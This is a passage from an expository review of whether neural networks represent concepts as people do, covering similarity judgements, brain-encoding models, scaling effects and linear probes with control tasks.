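Agreement with people also depends on how abstract the concept is. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, compared more than 200 trained networks with macaques, US children and adults, and members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. All did three matching tasks, which tested similarity of meaning, regularity of shape and relations between things. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices both diverged further from those of human adults. The networks' internal similarities still shared some structure with those of every human group.

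Larger networks may not close the gap between networks and people. *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), another account of the same project, reports that greater size sometimes helped with geometry and relations but could make a network organise meaning less as people do.

*Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2025) tested networks on 43 concepts, such as parallel lines and symmetry. Each test had six pictures, five of which shared the concept. The network's choice of odd one out was the picture whose vector was, on average, least similar to those of the other five. Random choice would be right 17% of the time.

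| Group or network | Correct |
|---|---|
| US adults | 85% |
| Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little schooling | 65% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 49% |
| ViT, a vision transformer trained on labels | 47% |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 40% |
| US children aged 3 to 6 | 38% |
| CLIP, its best version | 38% |
| ALIGN, trained on 700 million captioned images | 24% |

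Wang and Varma emphasise that the transformers did well or badly on the same kinds of concept as the young children, with correlations above 0.9. However, the correlations are based on only seven averages, some of which come from three or four tests. DINOv2's lead over the children is also small, at about five tests. Captions did not help here, which suggests that the best network for meaning may be a poor choice for geometry.

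A network that scores low on a concept at one layer may still represent it at another. Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, ran the same tests on every layer of ResNet-18. Later layers did better on most classes of concept, but earlier layers did better on rotations and other transformations, probably because training taught the network to give an object the same label regardless of its orientation. For teaching a concept such as "upside down", it is therefore worth trying an early layer before rejecting the network.

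Categories that depend on culture are another weak point. *Visual Categorization*, Wang's commentary on experiments with monkeys, explains that the monkeys learned rules such as animate versus inanimate but failed on culturally defined ones, and behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. An office's own rule for sorting documents is also culturally defined.

### What training on human judgements changes

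If a network organises things differently from people, one remedy is to train it on human choices. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this in three steps:

1. They took a large vision model and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, that made its vectors predict the THINGS choices and how divided people were about them. A penalty kept the map from disturbing which images were close neighbours.
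2. They used this "teacher" to produce human-like judgements for 10 million triplets of ImageNet photographs.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce those judgements.

To test the result, the researchers collected new human choices on triplets of images at three levels. Broad triplets contained images from very different categories, fine triplets contained images from the same category, and boundary triplets tested whether people judged two images to belong to the same class.

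| Triplets | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models could exceed the agreement among people because the correct answer was the one the majority chose, and individuals often chose another. Two recent multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models did before training, so newer models had the problem too.

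The weak results on broad triplets do not necessarily contradict the finding by Koepke and colleagues that vision and language models agree on broad categories, because the two tests measure different things. The boundary scores show that most networks can tell lizards from leaves, but a broad triplet tests whether a network judges a lizard to be more like a leaf or a dog. Before training, one of the models placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background, and afterwards near other animals.

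Linear maps can produce this kind of change without adding information. Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, one for "animal" and one for "green texture". The lizard is (1, 3), the leaf (0, 3) and the dog (1, 0). The inner product is 9 for the lizard and the leaf but only 1 for the lizard and the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Multiplying the first number by 4 and dividing the second by 3 changes the lizard to (4, 1), the leaf to (0, 1) and the dog to (4, 0). The inner product is now 16 for the lizard and the dog but only 1 for the lizard and the leaf, so the leaf is the odd one out. A readout for "animal" would work equally well before and after the change.

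Something similar seems to hold for the real teacher. A linear map was enough for it to reach 61.7% on the THINGS test, against a ceiling of 66.7%. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already fitted such maps on some objects and tested them on others. Most of the information people use to judge everyday similarity was therefore already linearly decodable from the teacher, but the teacher weighted it differently from people. This is encouraging for someone who can train a readout, but it counts against the stronger claim that networks arrive at the human organisation unaided, because the teacher needed millions of human judgements to match it.

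The weights still matter, since a concept that occupies a small direction is harder to pick out from a few examples, and the retrained models usually classified better from a single example per class. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that when 49 people rated 200 pairs of images on which the retrained model and a control disagreed most, their ratings consistently favoured the retrained model. However, the participants were instructed to ignore superficial visual features, and the two models differed in how much they relied on those features.

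Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models do not account for context. Their training moves a network towards what most people treat as similar, which may not suit a particular labeller. Someone who wants to teach the concept "camouflaged" might do better to start with a network that places lizards near leaves.

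## Comparing networks with recordings from the brain

People's answers in a similarity task depend partly on how the experimenter words the question. Brain recordings avoid this problem because participants can look at photographs or read sentences without being asked to compare them, while a machine measures the brain's response. A close match between those responses and a network's vectors would suggest that the brain and the network organise their inputs in similar ways.

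Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen and gives one number for each *voxel*, a small cube of brain tissue containing a great many neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG) detect magnetic and electrical signals outside the head. They show when a response happens more precisely than where it happens. In monkeys, researchers can also place electrodes next to individual neurons.

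### How an encoding model works

Most of these comparisons use an *encoding model*, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's representation. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used a typical version:

1. Show a set of images to a person and record the responses. This gives a table Y with a row for each image and a column for each voxel.
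2. Run the same images through a network and collect the vectors from one layer in a table X.
3. Using only some of the images, find the table of weights W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.
4. Use W to predict the responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings for each voxel.

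Raugel and colleagues divided the images into training and held-out sets in five different ways and averaged the correlations. Testing on held-out images is essential because a regression with more features than images can fit any set of responses, as can a readout trained on too few labels.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same picture never produces exactly the same recording twice. Suppose each recording is the sum of a response to the picture and some unrelated noise. If recordings from two showings of the same pictures correlate at r, then r is the share of the variance that the pictures cause, and

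highest possible correlation with one recording = √r.

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with a recording that any model could be expected to reach, given the noise in the recording. It is the square root of r, the correlation between responses to repeated showings of the same stimulus. If r is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5. A network that reaches a correlation of 0.4 then explains 16% of the total variance, which is 64% of the variance that any model could explain. Averaging over repeated showings raises the ceiling. Many researchers divide their scores by the ceiling, but Raugel and colleagues report plain correlations, so low values should be expected in their results.

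### Why an unlike system can still score well

The regression can use any weighted sum of network features that tracks a voxel's activity and leave out the rest. A network can therefore score highly without being similar to the brain overall, or even responding to the same property.

Suppose a voxel responds only to animals. Half of the photographs in an experiment show animals, and grass appears in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A network with a feature for grass and none for animals could predict the voxel's response with a correlation of 0.8, and so explain 64% of its variance. Held-out photographs from the same source would not expose this mismatch, so the experimenter would need photographs that show animals without grass and grass without animals, such as cats on carpets and empty lawns.

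Untrained networks also get positive scores. In the experiments by Raugel and colleagues, an untrained network had an average correlation of 0.03, a third of what it reached after training. Its random weights still pass on information about brightness and edges, which the regression can use.

### Vision models and the dimensions they share with people

The best-known early success was in vision, where Yamins and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep networks could explain much of the variation in the responses of neurons deep in the visual cortex. At first, as networks improved on vision tests, they also matched primate brains and behaviour better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recall in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this raised hopes that progress in AI would also bring better models of biological vision.

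Networks from different laboratories usually differ in size, training and data at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a good match. Raugel and colleagues therefore trained several versions of one vision transformer, DINOv3, from scratch. They compared the versions with fMRI recordings from eight people, who had each seen 10,000 scenes, and with MEG recordings from four people.

Training raised the fMRI correlation from 0.03 to 0.09 on average, and to 0.45 at the best voxel. The average correlation reached half its final value after about 2% of training. The models matched early visual areas first and needed far more training to match the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

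Size made a smaller difference. Models with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, respectively. The gain from each roughly fourfold increase in size shrank from 0.005 to 0.002.

To test the effect of data, the researchers trained three models with the same design on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more brain-like with training, and the model trained on ordinary photographs did best in nearly every region. Nobody composes a satellite image the way a photographer composes a snapshot, so some of the resemblance must come from regularities that most images share. This weakens the objection that networks agree with people only because people made their data. However, Raugel and colleagues attribute the resemblance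 to low-level statistics, which would be of little help in teaching a network to recognise specific categories, such as types of tank.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether networks match the brain because of their particular designs or because of something they all learn. They took hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and measured how universal each dimension was across networks. The most universal dimensions best matched human fMRI recordings. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

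This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful argument that networks converge on representations that people share. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a later study of 162 vision models, also supports it. Dimensions that recurred across models predicted both neural activity in macaques and human similarity judgements better than dimensions specific to one model. The recurring dimensions were also easier for people to interpret and mostly separated one category of object from another. The model-specific dimensions varied more within categories and had more to do with low-level visual properties.

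If the pattern held without exception, anything found in only one network would be absent from people. CCN (2025), a conference on cognitive computational neuroscience, held a session for supporters and critics of this "universal representation hypothesis". The organisers noted that, if it is true, there is no point in comparing models to find the most brain-like one. For a labeller, it would also imply that a distinction drawn by many different networks is more likely to match a human concept than one drawn by a single network. But a "dimension" in these studies is a broad axis of variation across thousands of photographs, and most intended concepts are narrower.

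### The fit has stopped improving

Networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual area. Mineault (2026), a neuroscientist who studies both brains and networks, writes in the essay *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that scores have been at similar levels for ten years. Mineault sees no sign that larger and more diverse training sets will close the gap.

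Linsley and colleagues found on three benchmarks that networks' alignment with primate vision is levelling off, and in some cases getting worse, as they reach or exceed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks have adopted visual strategies that primates do not use. Mineault puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy on the standard classification test, above which more accurate networks explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and agree less with human judgements.

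Raugel and colleagues found small gains from size, which is compatible with this. They compared sizes within one family of models, used fMRI instead of recordings from single neurons, and found that the gains were already shrinking.

Results on behaviour are less consistent. Mineault also cites a 2025 study by Gokce and Schrimpf, in which the match to behaviour kept improving with more data while the match to neurons levelled off. The results may differ because the studies measure behaviour differently. But if the match to behaviour can improve without the match to neurons improving, someone choosing a network to label things as people do should give more weight to behaviour.

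The unexplained half of the variance is also hard to interpret. It could reflect categories that the networks lack, aspects of the neurons' responses unrelated to categories, or a relationship that a linear regression cannot capture. An average over many neurons does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model tests only whether the network contains what the brain represents. Suppose the brain represented two features of an image, and a network represented those two and eight others. The network's features would predict the brain's responses perfectly, but the brain's responses would predict only two of the network's ten features.

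Muzellec and Kar (2026) ran the regression in this reverse direction. As Mineault describes, neural activity predicted the network's units less well than the units predicted neural activity. Muzellec and Kar conclude that some units reflect "biologically inaccessible" dimensions.

Part of the difference may come from the recordings. An experimenter has every unit of the network but only a small, noisy sample of an animal's neurons, so a feature might be present in the brain but missing from the sample. Another of their results is hard to explain this way. Networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it, were easier to predict from the brain than networks without it, and that difference must come from the networks themselves.

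Mineault interprets this as a sign that ordinary networks learn many brittle features, which work on the training data but do not generalise. This is a concern for a labeller because a readout trained on a few labels may rely on such features.

### A small shared core beside many other dimensions

The extra dimensions that Muzellec and Kar found seem to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that fewer than ten dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain. Mineault reconciles the two findings by differences in how the studies measured similarity. Chen and Bonner's method mainly detects directions along which the vectors vary a lot. A network can share a few of these with the brain and also have many directions of its own along which the vectors vary little, which hardly affect the score.

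In the earlier example, two networks shared one strong direction, their ten weak directions were unrelated, and CKA was 0.91. A reverse regression that weighted every direction equally would show that the networks shared only one of the eleven.

Brain activity also has many weak dimensions. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed fMRI responses to natural scenes and found that the variance falls off as a power law across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. The variance of the nth dimension is roughly proportional to 1/nᵅ for some constant α, with no sudden cutoff. After aligning recordings from different people, they found that people share these dimensions. In the paper's 2024 preprint, they argue that methods limited to the most prominent dimensions have missed most of the information about what a person is seeing.

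A calculation shows how much such methods can miss. With 10,000 dimensions and α set to 1, close to the value that other researchers have reported for the primary visual cortex of mice and macaques, the first ten dimensions hold only 30% of the variance. Yet the CKA between all the dimensions and those ten is 0.97, because CKA in effect squares the variances. So fewer than ten dimensions can be enough for a high similarity score even if they leave out most of what the brain represents.

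Mineault's account probably needs amending, because *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that model-specific dimensions contribute as much to a model's overall geometry as universal ones do. That study used a different method to divide up the representations, so its results are not directly comparable with Mineault's, but they suggest that dimensions specific to one network are not always weak.

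A broad concept such as "animal" probably lies within the shared core, while a specific one such as "a dog that is limping" more likely depends on weaker dimensions. The standard comparisons between networks and brains provide little evidence about those dimensions.

### Language models and the effect of scale

Language researchers use the same procedure with sentences or stories instead of pictures. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used encoding models. They reasoned that if the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains also represent the world as it is, any factor that makes networks' representations more alike should also make them more like the brain's. They examined three such factors.

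Three studies found that larger models fit brain recordings better, and one of them found that the fit, or brain score, rises with the logarithm of model size. But another study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector length. After it controlled for vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A longer vector gives the regression more features to combine, so some of the apparent benefit of scale may have nothing to do with what the models learned. A further study found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to encounter, fitted brain recordings almost as well as models trained on billions. Later gains in predicting text did not improve the fit.

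The second factor is the range of tasks. A study of 25 models found that training a model to follow varied written instructions raised its brain score by 6% on average. Another study found no significant benefit when it compared models of the same size.

Multimodality, the third factor, has the most consistent support. Models trained on pictures, sound or video as well as text usually predicted brain activity better than models trained on only one of these. In one study, however, the advantage appeared in language and social regions but not in visual areas.

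López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support the Platonic hypothesis, though not uniformly. Their assessment is qualitative because the studies used different recordings, models and measures. Controlling for vector length considerably weakens the evidence from scale, because a gain that untrained networks can also produce is not evidence that training leads to the brain's representation. The review's more useful finding is that middle layers usually match brain activity better than the final layers, which become specialised for predicting the next word. Someone training a readout for a concept of meaning might therefore start with the middle layers.

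### What the regression may be picking up

A language model's fit to the brain can also come from properties of the text that have little to do with meaning. For example, language areas may respond more strongly when a listener hears more words during the two seconds that one scan takes. If a researcher combines the model's vectors over the same two seconds, the result also depends on the number of words, so the regression can predict brain activity from word count.

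Sentence position can cause a similar problem, because the fMRI signal drifts slowly during a session. Suppose a participant reads passages of several sentences, and the experimenter assigns individual sentences to the training and test sets at random. Most test sentences then have a neighbour in the training set. The two recordings are alike partly because the scanner took them moments apart, and the two vectors are alike because the sentences share a topic. The regression can therefore predict the test recordings without capturing anything about how the brain represents the topic. Keeping each passage in one set removes most of the problem.

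In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) found that long sentences produced very similar brain activity in their own recordings, whatever the sentences were about. They also cite work in which untrained language models predicted brain activity well. In another analysis they cite, which used stricter controls, word rate and *static word embeddings* (which give a word the same vector in every sentence) accounted for most of the variance that language models could explain.

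Much of the similarity between language models and the brain thus seems to come from the meanings of individual words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* tested this by varying the text given to a language model and measuring how well the resulting vectors predicted brain responses to the original sentence. The meanings of the content words mattered far more than word order or function words such as "the" and "of". When the text was replaced with a different sentence, predictions were better the closer its topic was to the original's.

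This is reassuring for a concept such as "about food", which a reader can mostly recognise from the words, but it provides hardly any evidence about a concept such as "the employee threatened the manager", where a labeller would want the network to distinguish who threatened whom.

### Who did what to whom

Fodor and colleagues designed their experiment around this distinction. They wrote six sets of 18 sentences, and the sentences in each set used similar words. One set began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or changed the verb, and others swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all 108 sentences four times each in an fMRI scanner, and another 502 people rated how similar pairs of sentences were in meaning.

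The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare the recordings with four ways of representing a sentence:

- the average of its static word embeddings, which ignores word order;
- the sentence vectors of five transformers, the type of network behind current language models;
- a graph that records how the parts of the sentence relate to one another;
- a hybrid, in which GPT-4 labelled the role of each part and every role got its own vector.

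Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every method correlated positively with the recordings in the brain's language areas. Most pairs came from different sets, and the words alone are enough to tell those apart. The picture changed for the 918 pairs within a set:

| Representation | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
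| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative values arise because the swapped sentences use the same words, so their word averages are nearly identical even though the sentences produce rather different brain activity. The transformers' representations of these sentences were also too similar, but to a lesser degree.

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a sentence representation like the brain's, but they stress that this does not mean the information is missing. Other studies have recovered word order and grammar from transformers' vectors, and when Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate the pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838. Roles are therefore present in these models but have too little weight in the overall similarity of the vectors. A readout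 could increase that weight, as the linear map of Muttenthaler and colleagues did for the features people rely on.

On the pairs within a set, the human ratings hardly correlated with the brain recordings, and the transformers matched the ratings almost as well as the hybrid did. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the correlation was low because the tasks differed too much. The raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read one at a time. A labeller's concept is much closer to a deliberate judgement than to a pattern of blood flow, so on this evidence the transformers match such concepts better than their brain scores suggest. The five models are also old and small compared with current ones, though an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave broadly similar results in its later layers.

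### Brain-like parts that do little work

A good match to the brain also doesn't show that the network uses the matching part. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in 17 language models in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* They studied *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Human participants had done the same task with icons while the researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements.

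Pinier and colleagues ranked each model's heads in three ways and removed them in order, starting from the top. Compared with removing the same number of random heads, the greatest extra loss of accuracy was:

- 43 percentage points for the heads that contributed most to predicting the correct answer;
- 21 points for the heads that best represented the abstract pattern;
- 13 points for the heads that best matched the EEG.

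How closely a head matched the EEG had almost no correlation with how much it contributed to the answer, though the brain-like heads did contribute something. One group of heads attended to the odd item in the sequence, which people also tended to look at. Removing such heads hurt performance less than removing heads at random.

The brain data in this experiment are coarse, because they describe only how eight patterns differ from one another in an averaged signal. The result may not hold for finer recordings or other tasks, but it shows that a component can have a high brain score even if it only registers what is conspicuous in the input.

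### Whether prediction amounts to explanation

Neuroscientists disagree about how much predictive networks can teach them about the brain. In an exchange that *The Journal of Neuroscience* published on 11 November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether networks that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. The Transmitter reports on the exchange in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

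Mineault's side starts from the Platonic hypothesis. If capable networks and brains converge by default, the places where they diverge become central to study, because they reveal the brain's constraints and peculiarities. On this view, neuroscientists should investigate the unexplained half of the variance rather than wait for better networks to account for it.

Some researchers doubt that a good fit between a network and brain recordings explains much. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, warn that predictive success alone does not guarantee understanding. Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, draws a comparison with epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the positions of the planets without understanding their motion. *Breaking the jar*, published in The Transmitter, argues that brains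 evolved together with the bodies they control, so a model of a brain in isolation leaves out much of what shaped the brain.

Toneva (2026) takes a middle position in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. The paper accepts that nobody built these networks to explain the brain, but proposes that researchers alter and study them as biologists do laboratory animals. For example, they could train a language model further on brain recordings.

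In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of brain activity that learn directly from brain data. If such a model closely fits brain recordings, that will show that its training worked, but it won't be evidence that networks trained on pictures or text arrive at human representations unaided.

Labellers can leave much of this dispute to neuroscientists, but two points matter for their work. If they don't know why a prediction works, they can't tell where it will fail, and the intended concept includes unusual cases where it might. The argument about the body also applies to some concepts more than others. For example, "comfortable to hold" depends on having hands, and language models already match people poorly on features tied to movement and the senses.

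### What a brain score adds for one concept

A brain score averages over voxels, pictures and every property in which the pictures differ. Suppose an encoding model explains 50% of the variance in the responses to 10,000 photographs, 20 of which show limping dogs. If the model could not predict the responses to those 20 at all, the variance explained would fall only to about 49.9%. A network could therefore represent limping dogs very differently from the way people do and still match the brain as well as any other network.

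For a broad concept such as "animal" or "food", the recordings show that the resemblance between networks and people goes beyond the answers people give in experiments. Chen and Bonner's results suggest that it does not depend on choosing one particular network. This makes it more likely that a broad category will be easy to teach, although the similarity judgements already suggested this.

For a narrower concept, an experimenter could record brain responses to pairs of pictures that differ only in the property of interest, as Fodor and colleagues did with their swapped sentences. But someone has to label which pictures have the property before the recordings can be analysed. Using those labels to test whether a readout can recover the concept from the network takes much less work than recording brain responses. If the brain data and the labels disagreed, the labels would take precedence.

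## Testing for a named concept with a linear probe

Similarity scores and brain scores average over many properties, so they can hide a network's failure on any one of them. A linear probe tests for a single concept named in advance. Researchers label some inputs, fit a linear readout to the vectors that one layer of the network produces for them, and test the readout on other labelled inputs. If it gets these new cases right, the concept is decodable from that layer.

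### The procedure

For the concept of a Soviet tank, the steps are:

1. Collect photographs, and label each one 1 if it shows a Soviet tank and 0 if it shows an American one.
2. Balance the two groups. If 90% of the photographs show American tanks, a probe that always answers "American" is right 90% of the time.
3. Divide the photographs into training, validation and test sets.
4. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change, run every photograph through it and store the vectors from each layer.
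5. For each layer, fit readouts to the training set with several strengths of penalty. Keep the layer and penalty that do best on the validation set.
6. Run that one readout on the test set and report how often it is right.

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) looked for 28 emotions in seven language models. It put 70% of its examples in the training set and 15% in each of the other two sets.

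The usual readout is a logistic classifier. Given a vector φ(x), it computes the probability that x falls under the concept,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · φ(x) + b))),

and training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ] + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label of example i and N is the number of training examples. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second is the penalty on large weights that encoding models also use, with strength α. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to look for the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

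Equal numbers are not enough if the two groups differ in something besides the concept, as the tank photographs did in their weather. For concepts such as hedging (the use of words like "perhaps"), Agarwal (2026) made each negative example in *PoolBench* by rewriting a positive one without the hedging words, so both versions had the same topic and source document.

Agarwal and many others report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

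### Few labels, many dimensions and many layers

The vectors in current language models contain several thousand numbers, so a linear probe can nearly always fit a few hundred training labels perfectly, whatever the labels mean. Only the probe's accuracy on held-out examples is evidence about whether the vectors encode the concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better with fewer, more meaningful inputs. For 113 yes-or-no concepts, they gave the probe 16 or 128 features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the full vector. On average this did not help, even when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Plain logistic regression with a penalty is therefore a sensible default.

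Held-out examples can still be too similar to the training examples. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether vision models encode the typical colour of an object, such as yellow for bananas. If bananas had appeared in both the training and held-out sets, the probe could have learned to recognise bananas and label them yellow. To prevent this, they kept all photographs of an object in the same set. For a tank probe, all photographs of one vehicle should likewise go in the same set.

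Picking the best of many layers can inflate a probe's accuracy, just as it inflates similarity scores. Suppose a network encodes nothing about tank type, and someone tests a probe on each of 30 layers with the same 100 photographs. Each probe's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and if the results were independent, the best of the 30 would be about 60%. Real layers resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller but still present. This is why the layer is chosen on the validation set in step 5 and the test set is used only once, in step 6.

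With text, researchers must also choose which tokens to use. Agarwal compared 18 ways of condensing a passage into one vector. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat the common practice of taking the last token by 0.04 to 0.11 AUROC, so a low score may come from this choice rather than from the network.

### What the input already gives away

Chen and colleagues' colour study shows how much of a probe's success can come directly from the input. A probe on the largest model they tested named the typical colour of 80.6% of unfamiliar objects from ordinary photographs. When they removed the colour from the photographs and evened out the brightness, accuracy fell to 48.0%. Always guessing the most common colour would have scored 14%.

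Much of the original score came from colour visible in the picture. For the remaining 48%, the probes had to rely on something that a grey banana shares with other yellow things. The researchers also tested objects that they had recoloured before removing the colour. The probes could still recover the usual colour but not the false one, so they were probably not using leftover traces of colour.

For the tank concept, the corresponding baseline is a probe trained on the pixels, or on average brightness alone. If brightness alone gives 95% accuracy, 96% from a deep layer is little evidence that the layer represents tanks.

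A second baseline uses an untrained network of the same design. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to label each word's part of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. The probe was right for 97.2% of words, and for 96.3% when the layers on top of ELMo's basic word vectors were untrained. Training those layers seemed to have added less than one percentage point to the probe's accuracy.

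### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were doing part of the work themselves. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word it has been given can memorise the answer. To measure this, they made up a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

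selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so almost all of the improvement came from memorising.

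| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The table also explains why a probe does so well on the untrained layers. These layers make individual words easier to identify, and the probe can use that. A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained layers, but its selectivity is nearly 11 points higher, so it must be getting more of its answers from grammar.

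Flexible probes can work well. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to ten units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. But they found no setting that worked across tasks, and the linear probes needed much less tuning.

Researchers still need control tasks when they probe current models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained probes with a hidden layer on six language models. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The figure was 88% to 99% on the control task, so the high score on colours does not by itself show that the models encode colour.

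A control can also target one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states, from different points in its reasoning, would work when inserted elsewhere. Early states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. The same kind of control would reveal the shortcut in the tank parable. If every bright photograph shows a Soviet tank, shuffling the labels among equally bright photographs changes nothing, so selectivity is zero.

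Control tasks have been criticised for assuming that the vectors contain nothing that helps predict random labels, so that any success on those labels comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a probe built from a language model's own prompt reached 74% on random tags, while other tests suggested that the probe itself was contributing little. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure how compactly one can describe the labels given the vectors, including the probe's complexity in the description length. This gives a measure of degree rather than a yes-or-no answer, which suits a labeller better, but a control task is simpler to run and interpret.

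### Chess, places and dates

McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Language models may have learned human concepts from human data, which weakens most evidence from them. This objection applies much less to AlphaZero because it trained on no human games. However, people did supply the rules of chess and choose which concepts to look for.

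In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark applied linear probes to the Llama 2 and Pythia language models, using linear regression instead of a classifier because their targets were numbers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, and that their performance levelled off about halfway through the layers. According to *AdaptiveK* (2025), the findings also held up when the wording of the prompt changed. A linear map could thus recover the approximate locations of places from the representations of a model trained only to predict text.

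Later work has tested many more concepts at once. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 278 attributes of the 1,854 THINGS objects and tested it on objects not used in its training. The attributes came from descriptions people had written, and GPT-4o labelled which objects had each attribute. Models trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on attributes that aren't visible in a picture, such as what an object is for.

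That is encouraging for labellers, but the explanation is simply that things that grow on trees tend to look alike, as do things that people eat. A probe can do well on "grows on trees" by detecting fruit, but it would then probably misclassify strawberries, which don't grow on trees.

### The Othello board

The most instructive case is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs are flipped to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

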